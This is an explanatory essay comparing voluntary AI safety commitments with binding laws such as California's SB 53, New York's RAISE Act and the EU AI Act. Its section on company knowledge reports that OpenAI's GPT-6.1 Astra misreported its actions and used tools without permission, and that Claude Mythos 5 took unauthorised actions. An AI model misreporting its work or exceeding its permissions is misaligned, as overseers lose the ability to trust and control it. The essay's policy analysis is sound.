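# Voluntary AI commitments compared with binding regulation: enforcement, differing interpretations and the limits of disclosure

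## What voluntary AI commitments and binding rules are

A government that wants AI companies to take safety measures can ask them for a promise or pass a law, and since 2023 governments have tried both. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to act in a certain way. No law requires the company to make it, and breaking it carries no penalty of its own. Binding regulation is a rule made by a legislature or regulator that applies whether or not a company agrees and carries a penalty for breach. Wang, Huang and colleagues observed in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that much of the world's AI policy is voluntary.

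Most of these promises and laws concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Each promise or law sets a different threshold for what counts as a frontier model, so one can cover a model that another does not.

### Four degrees of legal force

The weakest instrument is a company's own policy. For frontier models, this is usually a safety framework, a published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that studies the safety of frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

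In a typical framework, the company names a capability threshold, such as a model's ability to give serious help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to build a biological weapon, and tests its models for that ability. If a model comes close to the threshold, the company tightens security around it and restricts what users can do with it. If those measures are not ready in time, the company halts the model's release or development. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. The company writes the document and checks its own compliance, sometimes with a board or an invited outsider observing. It can also rewrite the document, and all twelve frameworks provide for updates.

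The next kind of commitment is a pledge to a government. Officials get several companies to agree to a common text and announce it publicly, which makes backing out more embarrassing but not illegal. Wang and colleagues found that the best-known American pledges, made in 2023, had no mechanism for monitoring what the companies did or informing the public about it.

There is one indirect legal way to enforce the pledges. On the day of the announcement, the law firm Proskauer noted in *Busy Week in AI* (2023) that the pledges had no enforcement mechanism, but that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might investigate a company that falsely claimed to be complying. The legal ground would be deceptive practice, which means a material claim likely to mislead customers and can include a public promise that a company does not keep. In principle, the same reasoning applies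 to a company's own published policy.

A code of practice falls between a voluntary commitment and a binding rule, because companies choose whether to sign it but a regulator accepts it as one way of showing compliance with a law. The European Union has one for general-purpose AI, drafted by independent experts. IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, describes it as a voluntary tool for meeting the obligations of the EU AI Act. Companies that refuse to sign must still obey the law and show their compliance some other way. If a signatory ignores the code, it can no longer use the code to show compliance, and any penalty comes from the law itself.

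A statute with penalties is the most binding kind of rule. A legislature writes it, a regulator or an attorney general enforces it, and a company that breaks it can be fined. Companies may lobby over the wording, but they cannot opt out of the law once it is passed.

Voluntary commitments and binding rules can cover the same subject, and safety frameworks are the clearest example. A few companies first adopted them on their own initiative. In May 2024, sixteen organisations promised two governments that they would each publish one. Under the EU code, signatories define measurable tiers of risk, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, as quoted by METR. A company that departs from its own framework violates SB 53, but because the company writes the framework, it still chooses much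 of the content even when the rule is binding.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House announced in a review of its AI policy that Apple had signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

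The original text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises under the headings of safety, security and trust. In short, the companies undertook to:

1. Red-team their models, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults, using both their own staff and independent experts. The subjects include biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the control of physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and bias.
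2. Share information with governments and with one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, through a forum that they would set up or join.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training produces, and which in effect are the model) by limiting access to staff who need it and watching for insider threats.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes.
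5. Develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated audio and images, with tools for checking whether a company's system made a given item.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limitations, the safety tests and the uses for which it is and is not suitable.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
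8. Build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. The sixth calls for a document with a known list of contents, and a reader can look for it. The seventh includes the sentence "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which almost any company could claim to have done. This is an underspecified commitment, meaning one that does not indicate what act would fulfil it or what evidence would show that a company had done so.

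Wang and colleagues had this problem when they scored the signatories. The text had no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they split the eight promises into thirty yes-or-no questions, keeping the original wording as far as they could. The seventh became four questions, on trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children. Splitting the promises reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because a scorer still has to judge what counts as empowering a team. They advised governments to specify the goal of each commitment and the evidence that would suffice.

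The scope of the July commitments was another difficulty. Where they mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, this left out every model then on the market and any later model that only equalled them. A company some distance behind the leaders could have signed and had very few obligations for its next release. The administration changed the threshold for the September signatories. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the promises apply to models more powerful than the best the signing company has itself produced.

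The September text is softer in other places. Signatories give attention to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", a condition absent in July, and they share information in ways consistent with privacy law and their contracts. The text also opens with a new statement that companies' responsibilities differ depending on their role in developing AI. Some of these changes are reasonable for a list that includes Adobe and Salesforce alongside model developers, but they mean that "the White House commitments" refers to two different texts.

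Both leave some things out. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien note that the July announcement did not explain how companies would decide whether to release a model or let anyone download its weights, or how red-teaming results would affect a release. A company could therefore test a model thoroughly, publish an alarming finding and still release the model without breaking its commitments. The watermarking commitment also did not cover text. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI acted on information sharing by launching an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

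The White House presented the commitments as temporary. The July document describes them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and in September officials called them a bridge to government action. The companies said they intended the promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The drafters did not specify whose regulations would count, how closely the issues would have to match, or who would decide that the condition had been met. The change of president in 2025 did not settle the commitments' status. Wang and colleagues note that the Biden administration's executive order on AI was rescinded but that nobody undid the commitments.

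### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next major pledge directly addressed the gap that Ee and O'Brien had found. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The first sixteen signatories included all seven of the original White House companies, as well as Cohere and IBM from the September group. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and xAI. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) emphasised this geographical spread. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported, bringing the total to twenty.

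The signatories of the Seoul pledge promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Because this promise has a deadline and results in a published document, it is much easier to check than most of the White House list. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs under three intended outcomes.

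The first outcome, on managing risk, takes up five of the eight paragraphs and contains what is new. Each organisation promises to assess the risks of its frontier models over their whole life, including before release. It will set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain how it chose them. It will also describe the safeguards that will keep risk below those thresholds and the procedure it will follow if a model reaches one. It will continue to develop or release such a model only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards is below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the organisation commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". In the fifth paragraph, it promises to keep investing in its ability to do all this.

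At Seoul, the companies tied release decisions to test results, which they had not done in 2023. But each organisation sets its own risk threshold, with input from "trusted actors" that may include its home government, and judges for itself whether its safeguards have brought the risk back below it. According to a note to the text, it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, but the signatories did not agree on a common threshold or a common test.

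The second outcome is accountability, for which the organisations promise to assign roles, responsibilities and resources internally. The third is openness to outsiders. The organisations will tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. They will also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging their risks. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs, and each time the organisation in practice decides what is appropriate.

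In a preliminary paragraph, the signatories also affirm a set of "current best practices" that follows the eight White House commitments almost item for item, from red-teaming to using AI to help address the world's greatest challenges. They define frontier AI more broadly, as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed" the most advanced models. A new model exactly as capable as GPT-4 would have fallen outside the July 2023 text, but the newer text would have covered it if GPT-4 had still been the most advanced model.

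The Seoul commitments contain no clause ending them when regulation takes effect. Some supporters quoted by the British government nonetheless saw them as a step towards law. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

### Later instruments

Later sections refer to these by name:

- August 2025: the European Commission publishes the list of signatories to its code of practice for general-purpose AI, the companion to the EU AI Act.
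- January 2026: California's SB 53 takes effect, the date that The Paypers gave in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, under which agencies design a voluntary framework for developers to engage with government before releasing a model, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) explains.
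- 29 September 2026: six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge on internal controls and outside audits that Mascellino described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).
- 9 November 2026: governments and companies issue a joint declaration that cites Seoul as groundwork, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).
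- January 2027: two state laws on frontier developers, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, are due to take effect, according to The Paypers.

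## The case for voluntary commitments

People who defend voluntary commitments want different things from them. President Trump and some of his advisers treat company promises as the government's main answer to AI risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sees them as steps a company can take before a law is passed, and he also wants a law. Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, defended the 2023 White House commitments because she thought American politics was unlikely to produce anything stronger.

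The Trump administration makes the simplest case for voluntary commitments. After six companies signed the September 2026 accord, Trump said they "understand that they have to self-police" and called the document "morally binding" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave the companies' view, saying, "Safety is how trust is earned." If customers avoid products they don't trust, a company has a commercial reason to be careful and the government has less need to compel it.

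### Speed

A government can announce a pledge as soon as a few companies agree on the wording. In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023), Nonnecke argued that party politics so often blocks American AI legislation that the pledges "may well be the strongest possible steps." This argument has held up well for Congress. More than three years later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was still offering "an early outline" of what a federal law might contain. The argument is weaker outside Washington, because California and the European Union did legislate in the meantime.

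Nonnecke also expected mandates to end up in court. She cited *Washington Post v. McManus*, in which judges struck down a Maryland law that made online platforms publish data about the political advertisements they carried. The court held that the law compelled speech in breach of the First Amendment. A law that forced AI companies to open their data and models to outsiders might face the same challenge, which voluntary disclosure would avoid. Voluntary testing would also produce documents that the Federal Trade Commission could use as evidence against a company that had misled its customers.

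The administration also cites competition with China as a reason to prefer voluntary commitments. Trump treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, Basu reported, and promised on the day of the accord not to "stifle" the technology. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a rule that delayed each American release by several months could erase most of that lead.

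The China argument is strongest against rules that impose long waits and fairly weak against rules on disclosure or auditing. Publishing a safety framework, for example, takes a company almost no time. Amodei, who also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, thinks the United States has room to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei backs three bills on chips for that purpose.

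Pledges can also be quick to adopt because they require little. The Associated Press noted that the accord's signatories were already taking some of its measures or had previously promised to.

### Freedom to try different methods

There is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports giving government the power to block dangerous models. But Lifland also expects contested judgment calls about when to use that power, because the science of risk assessment is immature. If specialists can't yet agree on a test, a legislature that writes one into law has a good chance of choosing a bad one.

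Amodei and the AI Futures Project also disagree about methods. Amodei would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. The aim is to stop AI systems from building their own successors faster than people can follow. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland thinks even the short version is good practice for the technique, and a company can start, adjust or drop this sort of trial in weeks.

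Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in finding better ways to make models safe. A company required to use one prescribed test has less reason to develop a better one.

For this freedom to help the public, good methods have to spread from one company to the others. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When a recruit says they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice, and customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. The practice of letting outside evaluators work inside a company has moved quickly. Anthropic committed to it in September 2026, with access much like an employee's,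 and later that month the accord called for similar steps across the industry.

Amodei concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this defeats the purpose, because Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and its own practices are still "woefully inadequate". He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired. The evidence that the method is strong comes mostly from Amodei, who has an obvious interest in believing it.

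### Definitions that go out of date

A legislature that regulates frontier models has to define them, and the definition may become outdated. An antitrust specialist surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) made this point about a different AI statute, an exemption from competition law. The specialist wrote that Congress might codify rules that technology soon made "suboptimal or obsolete", while an agency can amend or withdraw its guidance much more easily.

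The 2023 White House commitments show how quickly voluntary terms can be revised. The administration tied the July threshold to the leading models of that summer, then wrote a different one for the September signatories less than two months later. It would be very unusual to change a statutory definition that fast. But the new threshold applied to the new signatories, and the original seven had still signed the old text.

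Legislators can avoid the risk of obsolete definitions by setting the duty in the statute and leaving the numbers to an agency. Under Amodei's proposal, for example, a qualified agency could substantially lengthen the waiting period. The risk is therefore a reason to draft laws flexibly. It favours pledges over law only if legislators can't or won't delegate, or if the agency is slow too.

### Reach across borders

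A voluntary pledge can cover any company willing to sign, while a national law applies to foreign companies only through their business in that country. China's Zhipu.ai signed the Seoul commitments without any government having to give up authority over its own industry.

The Seoul commitments cover a wide range of companies, including Chinese and American ones, but each signatory sets its own risk threshold, so two companies can both comply while tolerating quite different risks. The 2026 accord is narrower, with six American signatories. Lifland's group believes that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. It therefore thinks an international agreement is probably necessary and wants governments to negotiate one. Promises by individual companies might help show what such an agreement could contain, but they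 would not commit China's government.

### What companies know, and the OpenAI case

A developer knows more about an unreleased model than anyone else. Its staff trained the model, can test it for weeks before outsiders see it, and can compare it with earlier versions. Defenders of voluntary commitments conclude that the developer is best placed to notice a problem and decide what to do about it.

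OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports the case for voluntary commitments. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI's researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about which actions it had taken. It was also more prone to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

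This is good evidence for the argument based on what companies know about their own models. The company's own tests revealed the faults by comparison with an earlier model, and an outside regulator working from published documents would have struggled to find them. The company also gave up a product that it had been days or weeks from launching.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a limited sacrifice, though, because OpenAI still had other new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the announcement, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. Zeff described the decision as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

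Companies may also know about a danger and fail to act on it. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. By this account, the company had the knowledge and discretion to act but used them badly. Nonnecke described the general problem in 2023, when she warned that companies have strong financial incentives to design tests and write reports that make their own systems look good.

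### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic held back twice in 2026. It first paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including one where its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

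The second case is a purer test because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend) and better protection for its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

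The AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that the six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued the rest of its research. Researchers can keep finding better methods during the wait and apply them when the run begins.

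Lifland's group modelled the waiting periods in the same way, using the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work as milestones.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later |

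These are medians of very wide distributions, and the longer wait assumes that companies apply it to every small improvement in a model. But the comparison suggests that a modest rule a company keeps following slows AI progress more than a dramatic pause in one activity.

The estimate measures only delay, but Amodei said the main purpose was better security and alignment. Six weeks of work on protecting the weights could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day. Outsiders can't easily judge whether Anthropic used the time well. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and was moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that a false claim this public would probably bring out a whistleblower, which is a reasonable hope but depends on an employee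 taking a serious personal risk.

Nothing compels Anthropic to keep any of this up. It can end its 14-day experiment whenever waiting becomes expensive, and it is under strong pressure to do so. Its leaked share-sale prospectus, as Basu described it, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Defenders answer that abandoning a public promise hurts a company's standing with recruits, customers and voters. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

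That answer works while keeping the promise requires only a moderate sacrifice. It is weakest when a rival is about to take the lead, which is also when the promise matters most. Amodei is fairly open about this. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he considers a general halt neither feasible nor desirable. Competitors may also free-ride on a company that slows down alone, so the obvious next step is for several companies to slow down together.

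### Antitrust law and joint restraint

Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree to delay their models. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can delay its own model without making any agreement, but if four companies agree to delay theirs, customers may get worse products for longer, and a court may see the arrangement as a cartel whatever its motive.

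In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief said that its cooperation with two rivals, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had begun some weeks earlier. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes this sequence.

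On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in *Buist v. Anthropic*. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an injunction. They rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents, and argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. They don't allege that the safety concerns are false. They present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and this gives other executives a reason not to request one.

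The request for a waiver found little support in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal view "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He worried that the rules would keep new competitors out while the exemption let established companies cooperate. The administration later called the bid "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The administration thus wants companies to police themselves but opposes the exemption that would let them agree on a slower pace without risking antitrust action.

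Many lawyers think that companies can do a good deal without one. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Most of the specialists surveyed by the Chamber of Commerce also opposed an exemption, and between them they pointed to these alternatives:

- Companies can rely on the "rule of reason", under which a court examines an agreement's actual effect on competition instead of condemning it automatically.
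- They can work through a standard-setting organisation, which develops common technical requirements.
- They can describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge it.
- They can ask the Federal Trade Commission for an advisory opinion, or press both agencies to publish general guidance.

These routes suit some kinds of cooperation much better than others. Companies that share test methods or warn each other about attacks are not limiting what they sell. An agreement to hold back better models is much harder to defend. One of the Chamber's specialists pointed to *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 Supreme Court case in which engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding endangered public safety. The Court refused to accept that competition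 itself was the danger. A business review letter would not fully solve the problem, because it expresses only the department's own intentions and private plaintiffs can still sue.

Enforcers have not ruled out joint safety work. In Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior American official said they needed to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether these were a problem. For now, companies can promise common controls and audits at fairly low legal risk, but a common promise to slow down could expose them to triple damages. The *Buist* plaintiffs stress that no agency compelled the companies to act, and a binding rule on pace would remove that argument. One of the Chamber's specialists thought the major developers had already shown that their incentives did not favour safety, and wanted government to regulate frontier AI in advance.

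## The case for binding regulation

The main argument for binding rules is that they apply to companies that would rather not follow them. Careful companies are the most likely to sign a pledge. Meta, for instance, declined to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025 but still has to obey the EU AI Act.

A law also stays in force when a company's leadership changes, unless the legislature votes publicly to repeal it. A new chief executive or board can rewrite a company's safety framework, and several developers will soon have public shareholders to please. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, asked in September 2026 whether anyone trusted companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" to regulate themselves at the expense of profit, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

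Pledges also lack penalties. The White House accord that six companies signed that month has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out. The signatories also don't have to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026). Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders.

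The last argument for binding regulation is that companies should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own limit, but most of the people a disaster would harm have no say in the company. On 16 September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate to let government set enforceable standards. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called recent company commitments a step forward but said they would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, compared testing before release to the safety standards for drugs and cars, and said the country could not rely on "the goodwill of some of these tech CEOs" (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026).

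When a reporter asked President Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Even if he is right, the public has no assurance about their successors. But in the statement they signed that day, Trump and the executives acknowledged that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to Roll Call.

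Trump's adviser David Sacks argues that existing laws would already punish a company that neglected security. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done, The News International reported. Their reply is strongest for the worst accidents, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. As the possible harm grows beyond that amount, the threat of a lawsuit deters the company less and less.

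### Free-riding

Even a company that wants safer AI may do better by leaving the work to others. Suppose two companies, A and B, are deciding whether to run a long safety test before releasing a model. Each test costs the company that runs it $50 million, mostly in delayed sales. Each test also makes an accident less likely, which is worth $30 million to each company because a disaster at either would scare off customers from both. The table shows what each company gains or loses, in millions of dollars, compared with a world in which neither tests.

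| No penalty | B tests | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A +10, B +10 | A −20, B +30 |
| **A skips the test** | A +30, B −20 | A 0, B 0 |

If B tests, A gains $30 million by skipping and $10 million by testing. If B skips, A breaks even by skipping and loses $20 million by testing. A is therefore $20 million better off skipping, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both skip and break even, although each would have gained $10 million if both had tested.

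This is free-riding, which means benefiting from other companies' restraint without bearing the cost of restraint oneself. Promises do not remove the incentive to free-ride, because even if A and B both promised to test, A could still gain $20 million by breaking its word.

Now suppose a law punishes companies that skip the test, and that a company which skips can expect to pay $25 million on average.

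| Expected penalty of $25 million | B tests | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A +10, B +10 | A −20, B +5 |
| **A skips the test** | A +5, B −20 | A −25, B −25 |

Testing now leaves each company $5 million better off than not testing, whatever the other does. Both therefore test, neither pays a penalty, and each finishes $10 million ahead. Both companies should want this law, which is one reason an executive might sincerely ask for regulation. Several executives asked for it in September 2026 but met with little enthusiasm in Washington, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

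Real companies have more reasons to behave well than A and B do. They release models repeatedly, so each can respond at the next release if a rival cheats, and a careful company may attract customers and recruits. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed a training run, with no guarantee that competitors would hold back too. Neither decision follows from the simple version of the argument.

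But the example also leaves out the public. If an accident would mostly harm people outside both companies, A and B might both prefer that neither tests. Then even perfect trust between them wouldn't protect the public, which would need a rule that neither company wanted.

### What the three main laws require

Whether a law changes a company's choice depends on what it requires and how large the penalty is for breaking it. California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that covers frontier models.

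California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It is mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer has to:

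- publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and any part that outsiders played in them;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally;
- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers.

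All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The deadline is 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Developers also may not stop covered employees from disclosing a danger to public health or safety. A whistleblower who uses the internal channel is entitled to monthly updates on the investigation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

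The state attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or that makes a prohibited false statement. The penalty can be up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. It too requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, but they must report critical safety incidents sooner, within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

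The EU AI Act covers smaller models than California's law does. Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used in training. All but some open-source providers must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, attack it in tests to find its faults, assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

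| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Threshold for the heaviest duties | 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
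| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

Providers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The largest practical difference is what officials can do about a dangerous model. SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a release. A large developer complies with the law if it publishes its framework, follows it and honestly reports its risk assessment, even an alarming one. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can require the provider to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. For a company with a successful product, losing the European market would probably hurt more than a fine.

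### How large a fine has to be

A company that cares only about money will comply with a rule when complying costs less than it expects to lose by breaking it:

*cost of complying < (chance of detection × fine) + expected loss of reputation*

Suppose that a safety test would delay a release and cost the company $20 million, as in the example of A and B, and that a company that skips the test has a one in ten chance of getting caught. The last column of the table shows how much reputation the company must expect to lose before complying becomes cheaper than skipping the test.

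| Rule | Maximum fine | Expected fine | Loss of reputation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | None | $0 | More than $20 million |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 | More than $19.9 million |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $300,000 | More than $19.7 million |
| EU AI Act, company with $10 billion turnover | $300 million | $30 million | None |

On these numbers, New York's fine adds almost no deterrence. Even if detection were certain, a first violation would cost the company $1 million and save it $20 million, so damage to its reputation would still have to provide 95% of the deterrent. When compliance is expensive, a statute with small fines may deter violations little more than a pledge does.

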